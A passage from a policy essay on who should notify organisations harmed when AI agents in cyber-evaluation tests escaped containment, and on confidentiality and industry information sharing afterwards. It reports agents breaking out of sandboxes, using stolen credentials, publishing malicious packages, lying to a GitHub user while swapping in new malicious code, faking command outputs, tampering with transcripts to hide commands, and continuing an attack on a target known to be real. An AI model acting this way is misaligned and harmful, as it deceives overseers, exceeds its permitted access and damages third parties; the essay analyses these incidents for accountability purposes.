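|---|---|---|
| Developer | The agent's actions and reasoning, if it has the transcripts | The details of the test network; often the owner's name |
| Evaluator | How the network was set up, and what its logs recorded | A name the recipient would recognise |
| Intermediary | The user's or customer's contact details, and activity on its own platform | The reason for the activity, and what the agent did elsewhere |
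| Public body | Contacts at hosts and other agencies | Any knowledge of the incident until somebody reports it; often staff |

The developer doesn't always have the best record of what happened. Anthropic found the break-ins in its own transcripts, and told Irregular on the same day it told the three organisations. In OpenAI's case involving Irregular, however, OpenAI relied on Irregular's investigation for the finding that its model had obtained and used credentials to operate the affected website, and Irregular was still auditing the case when OpenAI published. Irregular was probably better placed to write to the website's owner, but OpenAI didn't specify in its statement who did.

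The two parties may also disagree about the cause. Anthropic and OpenAI both attribute the internet access to a misconfiguration. But according to Freestone's summary in *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* (2026), Irregular says the models were allowed internet access and the mistake was giving a fictional target a real domain name. Freestone is an executive at a security vendor, and the summary may have lost some detail. The affected organisation can change its passwords before the cause is settled, so the first notice should not assign blame.

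When a developer commissions a test, the developer should by default notify the affected organisation. It wanted the test, it usually has more staff and money than the evaluator, and the owner of a bicycle business has probably heard of OpenAI but almost certainly not of Irregular. An evaluator that designs and runs its own tests, as AISI does, should send its own notices.

### The routes through GitHub and the package registry

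AISI worked with GitHub to reach the people AISI's agents had dealt with there. An agent on GitHub sees usernames, many of them pseudonyms, while GitHub has an email address for every account. AISI reports that GitHub also helped remove what the agents had left behind and confirmed that some of their activity had broken its terms of service, so GitHub was itself an affected organisation.

A message from GitHub was probably also easier to believe. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, when a GitHub user flagged the agent's code as malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing, then replaced the code with a new malicious version while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. After that exchange, the user had good reason to distrust an explanation from another stranger.

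GitHub could not deal with all of the agent's activity, because the agent also sent people files through a separate transfer service. AISI contacted other affected parties directly. Removing fake accounts and comments can also destroy the recipients' evidence, so a platform should first save a copy and offer it to them.

A package registry is less useful for finding the people affected. Anyone can install a package from PyPI without an account, so PyPI would have no customer list to identify the owners of the 15 systems that ran Claude's package. PyPI's automated defences had removed the package weeks or months before Anthropic's notice, but the notice could still help PyPI look for related uploads. Anthropic later disclosed that Claude had published three versions of the package, so any public warning should list all three.

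The bicycle firm's cloud company may refuse to give a stranger its customer's name, but it can forward the message. The developer should then ask for confirmation that a person at the firm has read it, because a notice that sits unread in a billing inbox doesn't protect anyone.

### Whether the evaluator's knowledge counts as the developer's

Suppose the evaluator finds the bicycle break-in at noon on Monday and tells the developer on Friday. If the 72 hours start when the developer learns of the break-in, they start on Friday, and the developer can gain time by hiring evaluators that report slowly. If they start when the evaluator learns of it, the deadline passes at noon on Thursday, before the developer has heard anything.

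European data-protection regulators had to decide when a controller counts as aware of a breach that its processor has found. Their 2017 draft guidance treated the controller as aware as soon as the processor was, but under the final version the controller's deadline for reporting starts when the processor tells it. That works tolerably well because the processor has its own legal duty to tell the controller. An evaluator has no equivalent duty to tell the developer, so under the same rule the developer's deadline might never start.

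The duty to tell the affected organisation should depend on who controls the test. When a developer hires an evaluator, it chooses the firm and negotiates the contract, so it can require prompt reports. The developer should be treated as knowing what the evaluator knows, after one day's grace for the evaluator to pass it on.

AISI, which was not working as OpenAI's contractor, told OpenAI about the agents' activity six days after detecting it. If AISI's knowledge had counted as OpenAI's, a 72-hour deadline would have expired three days before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. An independent evaluator should have its own deadline and be held responsible for missing it.

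### What testing contracts should require

None of the contracts behind the 2026 tests appears to be public, so it is unclear what they required. Lowenstein Sandler advises checking for notice terms even "where you are not a party to the vendor relationship", but the bicycle firm has no part in negotiating those terms.

Contract law offers a partial way round this. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly gives it that right, and the contract can identify the outsider by description rather than by name. A developer and an evaluator could therefore promise to notify any organisation whose systems an agent enters during a test, and the bicycle firm could sue if they broke the promise. American courts have a similar rule for people whom a contract is meant to benefit. The firm would still have to learn of the break-in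 before it could sue, so the term would help most when notice came late or was useless.

Before each test, the contract should name one person to notify any affected organisation, and a deputy, with telephone numbers that work at the weekend. The evaluator should have to tell the developer about suspected outside contact within 24 hours, even if it has not yet worked out what the agent did.

The developer and the evaluator also each hold evidence the other may need. For example, the developer may have the model's reasoning while the evaluator has the network logs. Both should have to keep their records, exchange them after an incident and give the affected organisation the parts that concern it.

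Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although it thought many factors had contributed. That approach is worth writing into contracts, which could have the developer pay the affected organisation's reasonable costs first and then negotiate with the evaluator about sharing them. Irregular has raised $80 million, according to Freestone, and could presumably pay a consultant's invoice. A three-person research group might not be able to, so the developer should either cover the bill or require insurance.

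The right to speak may be the hardest term to negotiate, because an evaluator depends on developers for work and access to their models. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that Irregular had declined to say whether the same problem had affected other clients. By its own later account, Irregular had already told Google, whose incidents became public six weeks afterwards. Irregular cited its continuing investigation, and there is no evidence that a contract prevented it from answering. A client may reasonably want its name kept from a reporter, but no confidentiality clause should stop an evaluator from telling a company that an agent has broken into its systems.

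Developers can waive confidentiality when they want to, as Anthropic did for METR's investigation. Testing contracts should give both parties standing permission to notify affected organisations and answer their questions. Neither party should ask those organisations to sign a non-disclosure agreement first.

### What has changed since the summer

Most of the announced changes are meant to keep agents inside their tests. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models until its new practices for evaluators were in place, but those practices don't specify who should contact an affected organisation if an agent acts outside its test.

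OpenAI came closer to answering this question on 4 August, when it promised to review its approach to outside testing and establish "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes". It also planned to bring together national institutes, evaluators and other laboratories to work on shared practices. In a later technical report, it promised to name who decides on notices to affected parties. That would be useful, but an evaluator's staff also need to know whom to contact at OpenAI, including at night.

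Freestone reports that Irregular has expanded its manual reviews, set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions and started checking whether fictional targets share names with real domains. Irregular also promised a white paper on containment and on running cyber evaluations securely, which was still forthcoming on 24 August and does not appear to have come out since. The paper's announced topics do not include notifying affected organisations.

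In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI reported on 1 October that it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, and could resume most of them. On 12 October it published the technical practices it thinks frontier AI organisations most urgently need, which it plans to develop with industry. AISI would be well placed to draft a standard notice clause because it has had to notify outside parties itself.

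### When the evaluator is a government body

AISI is part of a British government department. On the day it discovered the incident, it briefed authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It took far longer to tell OpenAI. AISI also decided which outsiders to notify and what to tell them, and it assessed whether they had been harmed.

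A private evaluator would have much the same conflict of interest, but a government agency would probably be independent of it. The NCSC is the natural body to help a British victim, and it also supported AISI's repairs. There is no sign that it treated AISI leniently, but somebody outside both bodies should be able to check that the notices went out and were accurate.

AISI announced in August that it intended to have METR conduct an independent review and was still working out the scope. The review should cover the notices as well as the agents' behaviour. METR could ask the recipients when they were notified and whether the notice was useful.

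AISI is part of a British government department, so anyone can also request its records under the Freedom of Information Act, which they can't do with OpenAI. But the Act exempts information supplied by or relating to the intelligence agency GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, so some of the correspondence could be exempt. It would be simpler for AISI to publish the date of each notice without the recipient's name and let a parliamentary committee or the National Audit Office inspect the originals.

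### When the message does not get through

Three days after sending its notices, Anthropic still had not reached one of the three organisations. A published security contact can prevent some of these delays. The standard format for one, since 2022, is security.txt, a small text file at a fixed address on an organisation's website. The file must give a way to report security problems and a date after which its information may be stale.

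An eleven-person bicycle business is unlikely to have heard of security.txt. But it sells to the public, so it probably has a customer-service number, and somebody should ring that first. If the developer has only an IP address, public registration records will normally identify the network's operator and a contact for reporting abuse. If a company ignores calls and emails, somebody can write to its registered office.

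After a day without an answer, the developer should bring in the national computer-emergency team. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual* (2026) explains that the agency uses incident reports to help organisations, and that it cannot use voluntarily provided information for regulatory purposes. That restriction should make a nervous developer more willing to call. In Britain, AISI recommends the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to suspicious activity involving the domains and IP addresses they have registered with it. If the bicycle firm had signed up, the NCSC might be able to match the address in the transcript to the firm without going through the cloud company.

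These agencies have limited capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2023) warns governments that effective reporting schemes need substantial investment in the ability to respond. Constantin's *The US agency that defends federal networks* (2026) reports that CISA had lost a third of its staff and had to write a playbook during its own incident, after a contractor exposed government credentials on GitHub. CISA would not give a bicycle shop priority. A developer that passes a case to an agency should therefore remain responsible until somebody confirms that the owner has the message.

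The owner may also have received the notice and deleted it as a fraud. Quoting the exact time of the break-in doesn't prove that the notice is genuine, because a blackmailer would know it too. The developer can put a reference number in the notice and list the number on its own website, where the owner can look it up without clicking a link. The notice should never ask for a password or a payment. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organisations set up channels for affected third parties to report incidents, and a suspicious recipient could use the developer's channel to check whether a notice is real.

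Sometimes nobody notifies the affected organisation because the developer and the evaluator each think the other has done it. To prevent this, the designated sender can copy the other party on the notice. If no copy arrives within a day, the other party sends its own notice. The organisation might then get two notices about the same incident, but that is a minor nuisance compared with getting none.

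A volunteer who maintains free software alone in the evenings has no security team, and needs a different kind of notice from an organisation like Epoch AI. Epoch AI had the staff to publish its own account of the agents that probed its website, and it named the company involved, Trajectory Labs. The tester should send a volunteer a short, private message listing the fake accounts and the contributions that shouldn't be trusted. The tester should also offer an engineer to check the code, and pay the maintainer for any time spent helping. If the maintainer would rather not be involved, the tester can check the code alone and send the results to GitHub.

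## Confidentiality and learning across the industry

A private message to a maintainer protects only that maintainer. Sharing the same facts with other laboratories might also prevent their agents from doing similar damage. Testers have several reasons for keeping such facts private, and some are better than others.

### Whose secrets, and for how long

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A break-in like the one at the bicycle firm puts at least six separate interests at stake, only some of which are the developer's.

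The bicycle firm wants to keep its name and its unfixed security weaknesses private. The weaknesses no longer need to be private once the firm has changed its passwords, which might take an hour. Its name stays sensitive for longer because customers may shop elsewhere.

The customers also have an interest in confidentiality, because the transcript contains 312 of their records. Their home addresses will be about as sensitive next year as they are today. But nobody needs the addresses to learn from the incident, so the developer can delete them from any account it shares.

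Trade secrets about unreleased models belong to the developer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face incident, shows how OpenAI protected them. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. The concern is real, because a competitor can train its own model on another model's reasoning, but it fades quickly, because the leading developers replace their models every few months. OpenAI had stopped running the main model involved a month before METR published, although the training methods behind it may stay valuable for longer.

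Test content needs protection for as long as the test is in use. If the answers appear online, a later model may learn them in training, and its score will mean little. Even a description of a test can change how agents behave. According to METR, OpenAI's agents read the published paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. Because of that mistake, they put a great deal of work into tampering with their own transcripts.

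Legal privilege lets a company keep its lawyers' advice, and some material prepared for a lawsuit, away from the other side. OpenAI describes CrowdStrike, the security company that helped with its investigation, as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel". Hiring experts this way can bring their analysis under privilege, but courts don't always accept the claim. After the American bank Capital One suffered a large data breach in 2019, a court ordered it to give claimants its consultants' report, which it had shared with about 50 employees and four regulators. The court found that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. Cases like this make lawyers nervous about sharing what an investigation finds.

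But privilege covers advice and analysis, not the underlying facts. A developer can tell the bicycle firm which password its agent copied without handing over a lawyer's opinion on who was negligent. Privilege does not expire, though it matters much less once the claims have been settled or are too old to bring.

Finally, criminals could copy the agent's methods. If the agent exploited a software flaw, this danger shrinks as users install the fix. Disclosing that it used a default password adds no danger, because criminals already try those. Some methods have no single fix, such as the trick OpenAI's agents developed to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. Other developers need to know that this is possible, but they don't need instructions for doing it.

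### What OpenAI's disclosure did for Anthropic

The best evidence that sharing helps is that OpenAI's statement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its old tests, where it found three break-ins in two days. The statement was only a basic overview, and Fortune quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, as asking for far more detail "so we can learn from it". More detail would have helped people understand why the agents acted as they did, but Anthropic could start its search knowing only that models in a supposedly sealed test had reached a real company.

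The search also found that Anthropic's agents had used a connection somebody had left open, whereas OpenAI's had broken out through a software flaw. If OpenAI had warned only the laboratories that used the same package relay, Anthropic might have checked its relay, found nothing wrong and stopped there. Warning every laboratory can therefore be more useful than warning a few, even if the wider warning is less precise.

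AISI's case is evidence on the other side, because its agents began contacting real people on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so news of a sandbox escape may not have seemed relevant to its own tests. Anthropic is only one company, and it was already inclined to investigate. METR (2026) had also scanned its evaluations by 31 August and found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, though it did not say what had prompted the scan.

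Earlier sharing between developers might have got the warnings out sooner. OpenAI reported the relay flaw to JFrog on 6 July. Anthropic sent its notices six days after the public statement. If OpenAI had also told other developers on 6 July that its agents had taken over an internal system during a hacking test, and Anthropic had acted at the same speed, the three organisations would have heard on about 12 July instead of 27 July. That 15-day gain is an optimistic estimate, because Anthropic might have been less alarmed by an incident that had stayed inside OpenAI.

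### One fault, announced four times

The public learned of the break-ins in Irregular's tests from four developers' separate announcements over seven weeks. The break-ins had already happened, and all four developers had known about the problem since late July, so there is little reason to blame the damage on this delay.

Sharing findings in January would have prevented the most damage. If somebody had noticed the first known break-in that month, and Irregular had then checked every client's tests, it could have prevented Anthropic's three later incidents and Google's three in May, which affected up to six organisations. It might also have prevented the undated OpenAI and Meta cases. But companies can only share what at least one of them has looked for, and Anthropic did not find the January break-in until August.

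Because the announcements were staggered, legislators spent August and part of September arguing about rogue agents with an incomplete list of cases. Constantin argues that four laboratories losing control of four models is a matter of what models can do, while one badly configured test is a matter of managing suppliers. This argument is mostly right about the open connection but less convincing about what followed, because one of Anthropic's models continued its attack after recognising that the target was real.

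The delay probably mattered less to other laboratories, because Anthropic had already described the fault in its July account and urged them to search for it. But a company that had dismissed the fault as Anthropic's problem might have taken it more seriously if it had known that three competitors had it too.

Going first also attracted more scrutiny, as Arnold and Llerena had predicted. A joint statement from Irregular and its four clients in early August would have spread that scrutiny more fairly. The five would have needed a fixed date, or the most reluctant could have delayed the others.

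### Six channels compared

Public post-mortems (written reconstructions of a failure) reach everyone, including competitors, criminals and victims who never received a notice. They also have the best-documented results. OpenAI's short first statement led to Anthropic's search, and the Dutch cybersecurity centre cited OpenAI's account in its own warning. But the company decides what to include, and a full version takes time. OpenAI published its 37-page account, which Fortune (2026) covered the same day, more than five weeks after it linked its agents to the break-in.

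Transcripts let researchers see what an agent did and why. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works elsewhere, asked for one after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic promised a lightly redacted transcript of the run in which Claude published a malicious package, but withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. That caution is justified, because even with the name removed, a determined reader can often identify the victim from details such as an unusual error message or the exact minute of an upload.

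Transcripts can also be wrong. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 that METR examined, or about 7 per cent, agents had faked the output of a command. Greenblatt (2026) describes the fakes as easy-to-notice tests and says the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive humans. Still, any developer searching old transcripts for break-ins should know that some outputs may be fake. No developer is publicly known to have changed its tests because of another company's transcript.

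Independent reviewers see much more than the public does. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI and received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages. The reviewers told the public how the agents had organised themselves, and OpenAI used their findings in its own report. They did not see that report before publication, and their agreement with OpenAI ruled out checking how far the security breach had gone.

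METR also did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. It acknowledges that this affected its judgement while drafting and agreeing redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. Readers can reasonably trust the findings while suspecting that the tone is gentler than it might have been. In Frazier and colleagues' podcast, Frazier complains that the whole evaluation system is too discretionary and relies on companies' goodwill.

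Review terms have varied, and so has developers' use of them to withhold information. In October, Anthropic could have vetoed a METR review of one of its risk reports, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, discloses that in November Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. That assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, where trade secrets matter most. In the Hugging Face review, by contrast, METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the text noted. Trade secrets therefore look like a weak reason for withholding the main facts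 of a break-in.

Reviewers who work with several companies can also connect cases across them. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the same four developers as in the Irregular case. It wrote a private report for each developer, and each could approve which non-public evidence appeared. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving and wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst. Anthropic now gives a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also in early discussions with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face, which as a former victim would have good reason to ask whether other victims had been told.

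Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. All four developers in the Irregular case were members by then. Only members see what is shared through the forum, so a useful warning could have been sent without the public knowing. But Anthropic says OpenAI's public statement prompted its search, which suggests that no earlier message through the forum had done so.

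Information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, serve whole sectors, such as banking and electricity. A member reports signs of an attack, and the centre can pass them on without naming the member. Colour-coded labels show how far each recipient may spread a message, from red for named individuals to clear for the public. In 2012 and 2013, when attackers were knocking one American bank's website after another offline, the banks used their ISAC to help the next targets prepare. It is hard to measure how much damage this prevented. The White House proposed an ISAC for AI in July 2025. If it included hospitals and banks as well as developers, it could reach some of the organisations that agents might enter, though probably not small businesses.

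Aviation offers a clear example of what can happen when companies don't share safety warnings with each other. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's. The crash helped lead to the confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and other aviation workers send in reports, and NASA removes their names and alerts whoever can fix an urgent hazard. Anyone can search the anonymous database.

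NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people trust it, though nobody can count the crashes it has prevented. People trust it partly because NASA does not regulate airlines. A similar system for AI could collect near misses, such as the warning signs OpenAI saw in June before anyone outside the company was harmed. Anonymity would be harder to provide, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers. In July, anyone reading an anonymous report about agents attacking a large platform for sharing AI models would have known which developer was involved.

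### The dismissals at OpenAI

All these channels depend on employees knowing what they are allowed to say. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. It did not describe the information involved.

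Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said nobody had given him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

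The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The accounts are at least partly compatible, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing what he believes is his job. There is also no public sign that the dispute concerned information about an affected organisation.

It could still make sharing harder. An engineer who reads that a colleague lost his job over communications with an invited reviewer may send the next question to the legal department and wait. Companies can reduce that risk by agreeing in writing, before a review starts, what staff may show the reviewer and who decides doubtful cases. A company should not be able to punish an employee for a disclosure that follows the agreement. If it believes somebody broke the agreement, it should at least tell that person which part.

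### What the affected organisation may ask for

Hugging Face had more control over its story than most victims because it spoke publicly first. It then published a 23-page report to which OpenAI contributed, as Fortune (2026) described on 29 July. OpenAI's full account followed four weeks later. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, favoured openness. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* quotes him saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

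The bicycle firm might prefer that nobody heard about its default password. It should be able to keep its name out of the developer's account, along with details that would identify it or expose a weakness it has not yet fixed. OpenAI's technical report similarly called one affected platform "Organization 1". Staying anonymous in the developer's account would not release the firm from any duty to tell its own customers.

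But the firm should not be able to veto publication altogether. The developer's mistake is not the firm's to keep secret, and other possible victims have an interest in hearing about it. A developer could also easily abuse a veto by offering the firm generous compensation in return for objecting to publication, then claiming to stay silent out of respect for the victim.

Letting the affected firm speak first is more reasonable. Customers should hear about their stolen records from the shop they bought from, not from a newspaper. The developer can send the firm a draft, give it a few working days to correct mistakes and tell its customers, and then publish. It should warn other laboratories without waiting, since those warnings don't need to mention the firm.

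The developer should never ask the firm to keep quiet about the break-in, because the firm may need to discuss it with its insurer, its customers, a regulator or another victim. A settlement could keep the amount of compensation private, but not the break-in or the developer's name. No affected organisation has said publicly that a developer asked it to keep quiet, though one that had agreed to would be unlikely to say so.

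### Different details at different times

Different people have different reasons for secrecy, and those reasons stop applying at different times, so the developer can send different accounts to different recipients. In the bicycle example, suppose that at noon on a Monday the evaluator first has reasonable suspicion of a break-in. The times below are judgements, and most could reasonably be a few days earlier or later.

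| When | Recipient | What it receives | What the developer leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday if a password still works, otherwise by noon on Thursday | The bicycle firm | The full direct notice, with corrections later | How any unfixed software flaw works; details of the model |
| By noon on Thursday | The evaluator's other clients, then other developers and evaluators | The faulty setting, how to check for it, and what to search for in old records | The firm's name, customer records and details of the model |
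| By noon on Thursday | The public authority | The parties' names and the date of the direct notice | Customer records; details of the model |
| Day 20 | The bicycle firm | A draft of the public account, with five working days to respond | Nothing that will appear in the public account |
| Day 30 | The public | What the agent did, why containment failed, and when the developer detected it and told the firm | The firm's identity, unless it agrees; unfixed flaws; live test answers |
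| From day 30 | An independent reviewer | Transcripts, network logs, and the notices and replies | Legal advice; customers' names and addresses |
| Within a year | The public | The reviewer's findings and any transcript that the developer can safely redact | Personal data; the firm's identity, unless it agrees |

The warning to peers goes out as early as the firm's own notice because the peers' tests may still be running. It can be three sentences long and reveal nothing about a model or a victim. In the Irregular case, for example, it might have said that tests described as sealed had live internet access, that some fictional targets shared names with real websites, and that developers should stop the tests and search their records.

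The developer should give a reason for each redaction in the public account and name the event that will end it. Readers can easily check later whether a redaction marked "withheld until the software maker releases a fix" should have ended, but one marked "withheld as confidential" could last forever. The reviewer should be free to say whether anything important is missing, as METR did in November.

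A developer might object that competitors will guess whose test failed, and with four clients at one evaluator, they may well be right. The evaluator can help a little by sending the warning in its own name. The developer's remaining interest is mostly in avoiding embarrassment for 30 days. Competition lawyers may also worry about rivals exchanging information in private, but a warning about a faulty test setting should be easy to defend if it leaves out prices and product plans.

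The developer's litigators would prefer to publish nothing until all claims are over, which could take years. They can keep their own analysis of fault out of every account in the table. A safe harbour for developers that give prompt notice would reassure them further.

The bicycle firm could object that 30 days is too soon, because a local reporter might work out which shop it was. If the draft contains details that could identify the shop, the developer can call it "a small business" and leave out the date of the break-in, while still publishing the number of days between detection and notice. Customers who think 30 days is too long don't have to wait for publication, because the firm has had the facts since the first week and should tell them itself.

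Outsiders may suspect that anonymity mainly protects the developer. Sometimes it would, so the table keeps only the firm's name from the public, never the developer's. The firm is also free to publish everything on the first day. If it does, most of the reasons for waiting disappear, and the developer should respond publicly as soon as it has facts it can confirm.

Under this timetable, Google would have published its account in late August, about three weeks earlier than it did. The timetable would do less for victims whom no tester has identified. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, warns in Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that there may be victims "we might not know about". A private warning among the large laboratories also would not have reached the independent researcher whose agent entered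 WorkOS, because people who run hacking tests on their own don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum. They would have to learn from the public account, so it should describe the faulty setting in enough detail for someone working alone to check a sandbox against it.
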